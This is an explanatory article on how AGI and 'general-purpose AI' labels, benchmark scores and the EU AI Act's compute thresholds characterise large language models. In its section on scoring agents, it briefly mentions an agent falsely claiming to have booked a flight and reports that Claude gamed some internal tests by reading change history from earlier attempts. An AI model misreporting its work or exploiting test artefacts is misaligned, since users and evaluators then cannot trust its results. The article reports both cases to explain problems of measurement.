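# What "general-purpose AI" labels claim about large language models and how capability is measured

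## What the labels mean and what a test score can show

"General-purpose AI" and "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) are labels for artificial intelligence that handles many kinds of task instead of one. European law uses "general-purpose AI" as a regulatory category. A small group of researchers first used "AGI" as a name for their work, and AI companies now use it for what they hope to build or, lately, for what they say they may have already built. People mostly apply both labels to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. To judge whether either label fits a model, a reader needs to know what the label means and what the test scores used to support it measure.

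### From model to agent

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. In the main stage of training, the network predicts the next token (a word or part of one) in passages of text, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers to improve the predictions. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, whom Musser (2026) interviewed for *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, thinks this task is special because predicting text well requires grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world. Developers then train the network further to follow instructions and work through problems in steps. The finished model takes in text, and often images, and produces text. On its own, it cannot open a file or retain anything from one conversation to the next.

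The software around the model, called the harness or scaffold, makes up for this. Suppose a user wants to book a flight. The harness sends the model the request and a list of tools, such as a timetable search and a booking form. The model outputs text that names a tool and specifies its inputs. The harness runs the tool, adds the result to the text so far and sends everything back to the model. This loop repeats until the model produces a final answer or reaches a limit on steps or cost.

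For testing purposes, a model in a harness that takes a series of actions towards a goal is an agent, but the word has no standard definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) cites both OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and Anthropic's, in which the model directs its own processes and tool use. The older textbook definition is even broader. It covers anything that perceives its environment and acts on it, including a thermostat, as *AI Agents That Matter* notes.

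### Where the labels came from

Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article on military technologies to describe systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and could replace human intelligence in nearly any industrial or military operation. The phrase became widespread through a separate suggestion. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about AI with broad, human-level abilities, under the working title "Real AI". He thought that title too controversial and emailed friends for a better one. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Legg and his co-authors at Google DeepMind date the suggestion to 2001. Goertzel liked the echo of the "g factor", the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure. He was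 less happy with the word "general", because he thought that no real intelligence is totally general, though some are more general than others.

Legg and Goertzel described AGI as a machine able to do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues pointed out that this description doesn't specify which tasks or which people (*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, 2023).

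The other two labels are newer and make no comparison with people. Researchers at Stanford University introduced "foundation model" in 2021 for a model that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many uses, so the term describes how developers make and use a model. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 roughly defines a "general-purpose AI model" as one that shows significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. A model can meet that definition and still perform much worse than a human professional at every one of those tasks.

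The term "AGI" has come to refer to more capable machines than it once did. Goertzel told Musser that the human level is "an arbitrary point", and the early researchers expected machines to pass it on the way to superintelligence. Agüera y Arcas complains that many people now use "AGI" to mean superintelligence or consciousness.

### Four claims in one label

A label like "general-purpose AI" can imply at least four separate claims about a system: that it handles a wide range of tasks (breadth), does them well (level of performance), does them consistently and predictably, including when conditions vary (reliability), and does them without a person choosing the steps or correcting the mistakes (autonomy). These tend to occur together in competent adults, which is probably why people conflate them when they talk about machines.

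A robot vacuum cleaner that gets stuck twice a week is autonomous, because it chooses its own route without supervision. But it does only one job, does it worse than a person with a broom, and can't be relied on to leave the floor clean. A pocket calculator is superhuman and reliable, but only within a tiny range of tasks. Musser contrasts the calculator with the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate.

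Reliability is the easiest of the four to miss, because an average score hides it. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes a familiar experience in which a model answers one question correctly and then gives a confident wrong answer to one that looks nearly the same. Such a model can be very good on average and still hard to use, because the user can't tell in advance which questions it will get wrong.

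An AI agent's autonomy is partly its developer's choice. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) describes an imaginary agent whose model, tools and surroundings stay the same while only the amount the user has to do changes. A developer can make the same agent ask before every purchase or never ask. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) treats autonomy more as the ability to carry out long sequences of actions in complex environments without *needing* human supervision or correction. The difference matters in practice because an agent that nobody supervises may still need supervision.

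The well-known definitions of AGI require different combinations of the four. Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig based their 2023 argument that language models were already AGI on breadth. Legg and Goertzel's definition also requires a human level of performance. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus includes reliability comparable to a human's in his definition, and OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems" that outperform people at most economically valuable work. People using these different definitions could agree about everything a model did and still disagree about whether it was AGI.

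Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, used five families of AGI definition to assess the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under the family based on task performance. It failed under three others, including the one that measures how efficiently a system learns new skills. Under the economic family, it couldn't be judged without evidence that AI was replacing labour. Aguilera Briones alone chose and scored the definitions, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts are one person's reading of older systems. But the definitions clearly measure different things, and more capable models won't by themselves change that.

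Even with one agreed definition of AGI, partial progress would be hard to interpret because AI systems have uneven abilities. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) illustrates this with a definition of AGI as matching human experts at everything. Under that definition, a system that beats people in 80 percent of domains may be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what the other 20 percent contains.

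### The "Levels of AGI" framework

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind made the best-known attempt to separate the claims in November 2023. They reviewed nine definitions and proposed a grid with two axes. Performance is how well a system does a given task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given level of performance. From Level 2 upwards, the comparison is only with adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's English writing is compared with that of fluent, literate adults.

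| Level | Standard of performance | Narrow examples | General examples (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | none | calculator software | people paid to do small online tasks |
| 1, Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2, Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none |
| 3, Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | none |
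| 4, Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
| 5, Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | none |

A general system reaches a level by meeting its standard on *most* cognitive tasks. The authors judged that the chatbots of September 2023 were already "Competent" at short essays and simple programming but only "Emerging" at most other things, including mathematics and getting facts right, so they placed them at Level 1, "Emerging AGI". The mathematics rating was soon out of date. By September 2026, OpenAI was reporting that its model GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

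Autonomy has a separate scale with six steps. At 0, a person does everything. The AI then becomes a tool (a grammar checker), a consultant (a model that summarises documents on request), a collaborator, an expert that leads while the person gives feedback, and finally a fully autonomous agent. Morris and colleagues separated autonomy from capability because people can give a more capable system more autonomy but don't have to. They expected full autonomy to work well only at about Level 4 or above on the capability scale. Developers are already making agents more autonomous without certification that they have reached that level. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes agents that carry out longer tasks, more reliably than before, with less human oversight.

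The framework defines terms but doesn't provide a way to measure capability. Morris and colleagues proposed no benchmark, and they left open which tasks count and what share of them a system must pass. They guessed that the share should be very high but probably below 100%, since individual people are also better at some tasks than others. They treat reliability as part of performance rather than as a separate axis, objecting to Agüera y Arcas and Norvig that a model which can write code but isn't reliably correct does not yet perform well enough. That objection is fair, but a single percentile can't distinguish a consistently mediocre system from one that alternates between excellent and very poor results.

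In September 2025 the authors renamed Level 4, previously "Virtuoso", without changing its threshold. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from Google DeepMind, proposed a larger change in March 2026. It would profile systems across ten mental faculties, such as memory, reasoning and attention, and compare the results with those of a representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. On a specialised skill such as programming, that would be a much easier standard than the 2023 one, because most of the sample can't program.

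### What a score belongs to

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a marking rule, used to compare AI systems. A score reflects how a model performed with a particular prompt, harness, set of tasks, marking rule and number of attempts, though headlines usually credit it to the model alone. Changing any of these conditions can change the score even when the model stays the same.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (January 2026) reports that the company's model Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of published research. An Anthropic researcher then found that the marking rule rejected "96.12" because the listed answer was "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved randomness that made exact reproduction impossible. After fixes to the benchmark, and in a less restrictive harness, the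 same model scored 95%. Anthropic does not say how much of the 53-point gain came from the fixes and how much from the harness. It also had more reason to look for errors that lowered its own model's score than for errors that raised it. Changing the harness alone can make a large difference. AGI Society cites scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 in two different harnesses.

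Marking an agent is harder than marking an exam. An agent may say it has booked a flight when it hasn't, so a well-designed test checks the database for the reservation. Even this kind of check can reject a good solution. In one simulated airline task, Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the booking policy that served the customer better than the expected solution, but the test recorded a failure.

A model's score depends partly on elicitation, the work of finding the prompts, settings and harnesses that bring out its best performance. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 "Expert" in principle but thought it might be only "Competent" when ordinary people used it, because most could not write the prompts it needed. Skilled users were selling prompts to others. A low score may therefore reflect weak elicitation, and a high one may reflect more effort than any customer would make.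 A sound score does establish a capability, meaning something the system can do under the stated conditions at least some of the time.

How much of the time depends on how testers count attempts. The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all *k* succeed. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

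$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k.$$

If an agent succeeds 75% of the time, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds (pass@k) is about 98%, and the chance that all three succeed (pass^k) is about 42%. Over ten attempts, pass@k is nearly 100% and pass^k is under 6%. A programmer who can test ten candidate solutions and keep one that works will care about pass@k, while an airline whose agent handles refunds will care about pass^k.

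The formulas apply to one task at a time, so pass^k should be calculated for each task and then averaged. If an agent succeeds at one task 90% of the time and at another 50% of the time, this method gives a pass^k of 43% for three attempts, while cubing the agent's 70% average success rate gives 34%. The formulas also assume that attempts are independent, which may not hold. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the files' change history from earlier attempts.

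Burnell and colleagues argue against stripping away a model's surroundings to test it bare, even though so much depends on them. Companies often don't disclose how their systems work inside, the parts may be hard to separate, and a bare model would not behave like the product people use. They acknowledge the drawback that a model then seems to become more intelligent when it gets a better harness, much as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. If a system may search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures how well it searches rather than what it remembers.

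A test has construct validity if it measures the ability its makers say it measures. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. Contamination occurs when test questions or answers appear in a model's training data, so that the model may recall a solution it was supposed to work out.

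## The European Union's legal definition of a general-purpose AI model

In the European Union, "general-purpose" is a legal category that carries duties. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. A provider (roughly, the company that puts a model on the European market under its own name) must document the model, inform the businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Models already on the market before that date have until August 2027 to comply, and some open-source releases are exempt from the documentation duties. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Three weeks after gaining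 these powers, the Commission's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

### Article 3(63), clause by clause

The definition is in Article 3(63), and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* gives the wording as amended in 2026. It first describes how such a model is usually trained, "with a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale". In self-supervised training, the correct answers come from the data itself, as when a language model learns to predict the next token in a text. The clause opens with "including where", so this kind of training is not required.

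The model must then display "significant generality" and be "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". Article 3 doesn't define generality, competence or a distinct task, or say how many tasks make a wide range. Recitals, the numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law, guide how the articles are interpreted. Recital 98, quoted in the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), treats the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) as one possible sign of generality. Under the recital, a model with at least a billion parameters and large-scale self-supervised training should count as general and as competent at many tasks. Since the same test settles both conditions, it is hard to see what "significant generality" adds to the wide range of tasks. *General-purpose AI models*, by the German regulator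 Bundesnetzagentur, summarises them as models that can serve various purposes, which comes close to restating the name.

It must also be possible to integrate the model "into a variety of downstream systems or applications". One business might build a legal search tool on a model and another a homework helper, and both depend on the provider to tell them what the model can and can't do. This is the main reason for the documentation duties. The clause only requires that integration be possible, so a model can meet it even if its developer uses it only in its own chatbot. The Commission even treats a model that a company uses only internally as being on the market if that use is essential to a product or service for others.

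The last clause excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. A laboratory's most capable model may therefore fall outside the definition while it remains a prototype.

### The model and the system around it

Article 3(66) separately defines a "general-purpose AI system" as an AI system that is based on a general-purpose AI model and can serve a variety of purposes, whether people use it directly or build it into other systems. Legislators distinguished models from systems "to enable legal certainty", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 97*. The distinction resembles the one between a model and the same model in a harness. A chatbot that drafts letters, explains contracts and writes code is a general-purpose system. An airline's refund assistant may run on the same model, but it isn't a general-purpose system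 because it has only one purpose. The model is still general-purpose, and its provider still has the Act's duties for providers of such models.

Article 3(66) requires only that a general-purpose AI system be based on a general-purpose AI model and be able to serve various purposes. It does not include the word "competently". A dozen narrow programs behind one menu would not count, even if together they served many purposes, because no general-purpose model underlies them.

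The distinction also affects who supervises a product. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gives the AI Office sole authority over most systems built on a general-purpose model from the same developer or corporate group. National authorities still supervise some of these systems, such as those that courts or border agencies use.

### The threshold of 10²³ operations

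It is hard to tell from Article 3(63) alone whether a model qualifies. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) set a more easily checked test, under which a model normally counts if its training took more than $10^{23}$ floating-point operations (FLOP) and it can generate language, as text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A floating-point operation is a single step of computer arithmetic, such as a multiplication. The Commission chose language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. It also included image and video models because it thought their output was flexible enough, though their range is usually narrower.

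For many large language models, a rule of thumb gives the training compute $C$ from the number of parameters $P$ and the number of training tokens $D$:

$$C \approx 6 \times P \times D.$$

The 6 comes from the arithmetic of training. Running one token through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A model with one billion parameters therefore reaches the threshold when

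$$D \approx \frac{10^{23}}{6 \times 10^{9}} \approx 1.7 \times 10^{13},$$

or after about 17 trillion tokens.

The Commission's April 2025 consultation draft set the threshold at $10^{22}$, which the same model would pass after training on 1.7 trillion tokens. The Commission raised it because academic groups and non-profits had trained several of the draft's reference models below $10^{23}$ only for research, and it considered those models unrepresentative of the ones the Act should cover. Who trains small models is a reasonable basis for deciding whom to regulate, but it is no reason to think that a model at $5 \times 10^{22}$ is less general than one at $2 \times 10^{23}$.

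The guidelines' annex contains estimates for real but unnamed models, which show how loosely compute and size are connected:

| Language model | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Above 10²³? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10²² | no |
| C | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10²³ | yes |
| F | 2.5 billion | 12 trillion | 1.8 × 10²³ | yes |
| G | 2.6 billion | about 10 trillion | 1.5 × 10²³ | yes |

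Model A has more than six times as many parameters as Model C, yet only Model C passes the threshold. Under Recital 98, Model A would probably count as general-purpose, because it has well over a billion parameters and a large amount of training data. Model G is an even odder case, because its developers had only 61 billion tokens of text and trained it on them 164 times. Each repetition adds as much to the compute figure as the same amount of new text would, but presumably does much less to widen the range of things the model can do.

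### Exceptions in both directions

The threshold is only indicative. A model that meets the definition is general-purpose even if it falls below the threshold. In exceptional cases, a model above the threshold is not general-purpose because it lacks significant generality or can't do a wide range of tasks competently.

Most of the Commission's examples are large but narrow models, each trained with $10^{24}$ FLOP. A speech transcription model passes both parts of the threshold test, since it outputs text, but falls outside the category because transcribing is all it does well. Chess programs and weather models fail the test because they generate neither language nor pictures from text. The Commission gives no example of a model below $10^{23}$ FLOP that counts because it is general. The provider of such a model has to decide whether it is general enough without a list of tasks to judge it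 by.

Some of the Commission's examples are hard to reconcile. A text-to-image model can be general-purpose because it produces a wide range of pictures, but a model that writes songs from text prompts and lyrics does not qualify if music is the only thing it does competently. The Commission doesn't explain why varied pictures count as distinct tasks when varied songs do not.

### Why the regulator counts compute

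The Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" but uses it for practical reasons. It considers a full list of the required tasks and capabilities unfeasible because these models have so many uses. Many companies, some of them small, must work out whether the rules apply to them, so the check has to be inexpensive. Compute combines the size of a model and the amount of training data in one number that developers can estimate fairly easily. They can estimate it before training starts because they have to reserve the computers in advance, whereas benchmarks require an existing model. The Commission's announcement, *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), gives legal certainty as the overall aim.

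It is debatable how much certainty the threshold provides, because the guidelines are not binding and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. Estimates of training compute may also be off by up to 30%, and one of the annex's examples, an image generator with a billion parameters, is almost exactly at the threshold of $10^{23}$ FLOP. Most commercial language models are far enough above the threshold that these uncertainties don't matter. A company training a chatbot with $10^{24}$ FLOP on text from across the internet can be fairly sure that it has made a general-purpose model.

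Compute has a more basic weakness as a measure of *generality*, because it counts the arithmetic used in training regardless of what the training was for, so a model that only forecasts weather can use ten times the threshold amount. Compute also misses some sources of ability. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, and the compute used to train the larger model need not count towards the smaller one's total. A better harness can also greatly change what a model gets done without adding to the figure.

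The Commission also uses compute when one company modifies another's model. The modifier becomes a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. Few modifications were that large in 2025. Training with far less compute could still change what a model does well without meeting the test.

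### The presumption at 10²⁵

The Act itself sets a second threshold, a hundred times higher. If training a general-purpose model took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP in total, the Act presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. By the same rule of thumb, a model with 100 billion parameters would reach this threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. This threshold counts more kinds of compute than the lower one, including the compute a developer uses to generate private synthetic data, even data it later discards.

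A model with high-impact capabilities counts as a general-purpose model "with systemic risk". Its provider must evaluate it, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave). The provider must also assess and reduce Union-wide risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Open-source models in this class lose their exemptions. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass the threshold, which can be before training begins. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

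At this level, a provider may still argue that its model isn't among the most advanced despite its training compute. It should support the argument with benchmark results, or with forecasts if the model isn't finished. The Commission strongly advises providers to also describe the tools they expect the model to use, which is sensible because scores can depend heavily on them. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It can't rely on safety measures in its argument, because the Commission regards them as ways of managing a risk that the model still poses.

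High-impact capabilities are defined relative to the most advanced models, but the compute threshold of $10^{25}$ is fixed. As developers use more compute, more models pass it without being close to the most capable. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their companies, and that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. An internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the priorities for 2026, according to the LexisNexis summary *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). By April the Commission hadn't committed to a change, and Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass the threshold within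 months. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, had already questioned whether the Act was future-proof.

The Digital Omnibus of July 2026 did not change the definitions of a general-purpose AI model and a general-purpose AI system in Articles 3(63) and 3(66). Its text, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), changes the definition of a "safety component" in Article 3 and adds definitions of two classes of smaller company. It does not change the articles that contain the $10^{25}$ presumption and the providers' duties. The Commission can change the $10^{25}$ figure by a delegated act, without a new law.

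### Competence without a pass mark

Breadth is the only one of the four claims a label like "general-purpose AI" can imply that the legal definition clearly includes. The definition nominally includes performance, since the model must work "competently", but it sets no pass mark and doesn't compare the model with any group of people, as definitions of AGI that require human-level ability do. In 2023 Morris and colleagues placed ChatGPT below their own "Competent" level, which requires a system to match the median skilled adult. Yet the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, lists OpenAI's GPT models, the family behind ChatGPT, as an example of what the Act's general-purpose chapter covers. The legal standard of competence seems to be lower. The guidelines come closest to setting a minimum in their example of a sound-effects model that can produce speech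 but can't stay consistent through a brief conversation. The Commission treats that speech as low-quality.

The definition doesn't include reliability, so an inconsistent model could qualify, and its provider wouldn't need to report any of the consistency measures that researchers have developed for agents. It also has no test of autonomy. The Act describes an AI *system* as operating with "varying levels of autonomy", but no particular level makes a system general-purpose.

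These omissions are mostly defensible for the Act's purposes. A mediocre model used in many products can do more damage than an excellent one that nobody uses, and businesses that build on the mediocre model need its documentation at least as much. A high pass mark would exempt the models whose limits people most need to know about. But because of these omissions, a company can't cite its model's legal status as evidence that the model is good, dependable or able to work alone. The Commission has said that it may later use benchmarks to decide which models are general-purpose. It would then have to choose the tasks and the pass mark that the Act leaves out.

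## The AGI score based on human cognitive tests

Unlike the AI Act, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) specifies both the tasks and the standard of performance. It defines AGI as AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult, and scores models from 0 to 100% on tasks adapted from tests that psychologists give to people. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and its GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. The paper's 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, Gary Marcus and Kevin McGrew, a specialist in measuring human abilities.

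The definition leaves out physical skills and the ability to make money. OpenAI and Microsoft had reportedly treated $100 billion in profit as a mark of AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues object that the iPhone also generates billions of dollars without being generally intelligent.

### The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Factor analysis, which grew out of his work, is a technique for finding a small number of underlying quantities, called factors, that could explain such correlations. If vocabulary and reading scores correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on mentally rotating shapes, the analysis will tend to group vocabulary and reading under one factor.

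A century of these analyses produced the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which arranges human abilities in three levels. The top level is general intelligence, or *g*. The middle level contains broad abilities such as reasoning about new problems, acquired knowledge and processing speed. The bottom level contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as repeating a string of digits or keeping a beat. Nearly all major IQ tests now follow this structure, according to *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025).

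Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the middle level into ten domains worth 10 points each and divided each domain's points among narrower abilities. The total is the sum of these points, not an estimate of *g*.

| Domain (10 points each) | One of the tasks | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | get top marks in American school exams in two sciences | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | find the typos in a document of several pages | 6 | 10 |
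| Mathematics | solve problems from arithmetic up to multivariable calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | work out the rule behind a grid of shapes | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | answer questions about a film just watched | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | recall a phone number after 48 hours' worth of other experiences | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | list uses for a pencil in one minute | 4 | 4 |
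| Visual processing | pick the flat pattern that won't fold into a given cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | transcribe speech recorded in a noisy place | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | say which of two numbers is larger, as fast as an average educated adult | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Fourati gives GPT-5's total score as 58%, but the detailed scores in Fourati's appendix average 57%, which is the total in the current version of *A Definition of AGI*.

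### How the marking works

Many of the points are all-or-nothing. To get the 2 points for visual reasoning, a model must score above 80% on each of five benchmarks, one of which tests clock reading. To get the 4 points for not inventing facts, it must give false answers to fewer than 5% of the questions in the SimpleQA set, without searching the internet. GPT-5 got none of these 6 points. Because the pass marks are so demanding, a model that scores zero can often still do the task to some extent.

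The grids of shapes, known as Raven's Progressive Matrices, are scored on a graded scale. A model takes the test once with the shapes drawn and once with them described in words. On each version, it gets 0 points for a score below the human median, 1 point from the median to the 90th percentile, and 2 points from the 90th percentile up. The test items are private so that models can't have seen them in training.

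The division of points within domains is hard to defend in detail. Transcribing speech is worth 4 points, as much as both versions of Raven's matrices together and four times as much as planning. Reliability and autonomy, the other two things that a label like AGI can imply, barely count toward the score. The closest items are not inventing facts, worth 4 points, and planning, worth 1 point.

The human standard is also higher than the definition suggests. A top mark in the school exams usually puts a student in about the top fifth of those who sit them, and "A Definition of AGI" acknowledges that 100% describes a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on the list, not simply someone with a degree. It doesn't report scores for any people. A typical well-educated adult would probably score below 100%, but we don't know how far below, so it is difficult to tell how far a score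 of 57% is from human level.

Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks instead of a fixed set of questions. Anyone can mark a model by hand with the best tests available at the time, and a pass on an existing benchmark counts only if the model also does well on reworded or similar questions. The scheme should therefore stay useful for longer than an ordinary benchmark, whose questions can become too easy for new models or end up in their training data. But two careful markers may give the same model different scores.

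### A jagged profile

Researchers call a profile like GPT-5's "jagged" because the model is at or above the level of an educated adult in some domains and far below it in others. If a person got full marks in mathematics but could not remember a phone number for two days, it would suggest a neurological problem.

The total also does not show which abilities improved. GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, and 12 of those points were for seeing, hearing and holding images in mind, which the tested version of GPT-4 could not do. Another 7 were for reasoning, 6 for mathematics, and 5 for language and general knowledge.

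Each domain is capped at 10 points, so the score records a model's weaknesses in more detail than its strengths. GPT-5 already has full marks in mathematics, so a newer model that solves research-level problems can't score higher there.

### Workarounds for missing memory

Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, and Hendrycks and colleagues consider this lack perhaps the most significant obstacle to AGI. The model is tested in a new session, without external tools, after days' worth of other experiences. It must recall phone numbers, answer questions about a 3,000-word story, recognise the faces of people it has met and apply a user's style preferences without a reminder. A language model's weights don't change during use, so the model itself keeps nothing from the earlier session.

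Users may not notice the gap in memory because developers work around it. A model can take in a very long text at once, so a programmer can paste in a whole codebase every time instead of expecting the model to remember it. "A Definition of AGI" calls such a workaround a "capability contortion", in which a strength (here working memory) compensates for a weakness. The paper argues that this workaround is expensive, strains the model's attention and won't work for tasks that build on weeks of experience. Web search is another example. It compensates for a model's unreliable recall of facts from training and hides the lack of any memory of its past interactions with a user. The paper suggests that a real solution might be an added module that keeps adjusting the model's weights as the model gains experience.

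It is debatable whether these workarounds should count against a model. People also use notebooks, and Burnell and colleagues argue for testing AI products as people use them. A chatbot that saves notes about its user and loads them into the next conversation might pass some of the storage tests. The rules ban "external tools", such as internet search, but don't make clear whether a file of saved notes counts as one. They also allow search in the current affairs test, where a model without it would have no information about events after its training data ended. The workaround matters more than the missing faculty for predicting what a product can do, at least until a task requires more than the workaround can handle.

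### What an average hides

Suppose a system scores 100% in nine domains and zero in the tenth. Its arithmetic mean is

$$\frac{9 \times 100\% + 0\%}{10} = 90\%.$$

The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the whole result zero:

$$\left(1^9 \times 0\right)^{1/10} = 0.$$

Hendrycks and colleagues use almost the same example to show a limitation of their own total score. They warn that a system that scored 90% but had no long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the ten domain scores alongside the total. They also compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest part, which fits poorly with a score that adds up the parts.

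Fourati proposed a replacement the same month. It uses a family of averages in which an exponent *p* controls how far strong domains can make up for weak ones. If $s_i$ is the score in domain *i*, from 0 to 1, then

$$\text{AGI}_p = \left(\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}, \qquad \text{AGI}_{\text{AUC}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{-1}^{1} \text{AGI}_p \, dp.$$

The formula gives the arithmetic mean at *p* = 1, the geometric mean at *p* = 0, and the harmonic mean, which the lowest scores dominate, at *p* = −1. The final score is the average of the results over all values of *p* from −1 to 1. GPT-5 gets 58% at *p* = 1, 50% at *p* = 0.5, 16% at *p* = 0, and roughly zero at *p* = −0.5 and below. Its final score is 24%, compared with 7% for GPT-4.

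GPT-5 has a zero in one domain, which would normally make its geometric mean zero. The reported mean is 16% because Fourati replaces every zero with 0.000001 to keep the formula from breaking down. With this adjustment, the system with nine perfect domains would have a geometric mean of 25% instead of zero, since the tenth root of 0.000001 is about 0.25. The adjustment has less effect on the final score, which would still be about 22% for GPT-5 without it.

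The 57% and 24% scores use essentially the same test results but differ in how much a strength in one domain can offset a weakness in another. Adding up points allows a full offset, while Fourati assumes that strengths mostly can't make up for weaknesses. Under his method, the system with nine perfect domains gets only about 38%, the highest score possible for any system with a zero in any domain. Fourati also considers a hypothetical successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% on memory storage and is otherwise identical. Its arithmetic mean would be just three points higher, but its coherence score would more than double, to over 50%.

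Whether a weakness should count this heavily depends on the work. A model needs to remember last week to manage a client's affairs, but not to draft a single letter. The strict version is awkward as a general definition of intelligence, because a profoundly deaf adult with full marks in everything else could not score above 38%, though few would deny that such a person has general intelligence. Simply adding the scores causes a milder form of the same problem, since that person still could not reach 100%.

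The coherence score also depends on how finely the tester divides the abilities. When Fourati applied the geometric mean inside the domains, GPT-5's reasoning score fell from 70% to 19%, or to 5% with the sub-tests weighted equally. Its hearing score fell from 60% to almost zero. Fourati concludes that 24% is an upper bound. But many of the zeros inside the domains mean that the model missed a pass mark, and a strict average treats a near miss as a complete lack of the ability.

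To support the lower figure, Fourati points out that GPT-5 scored between about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier version of the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3, and that GPT-4's 7% is close to its 6% on another hard reasoning test. This is weak evidence because percentages from different tests have no common scale. A harder or easier set of puzzles would have produced different numbers for the same models.

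### Whether human tests carry over to models

Fourati's better argument is that human abilities depend on one another, as when limited working memory holds back reasoning. But that finding, like the CHC scheme as a whole, comes from studying people. Psychologists can learn a lot from a short test because they have checked, in large numbers of people, what else its results correlate with. Nobody can assume that the same correlations hold in a language model.

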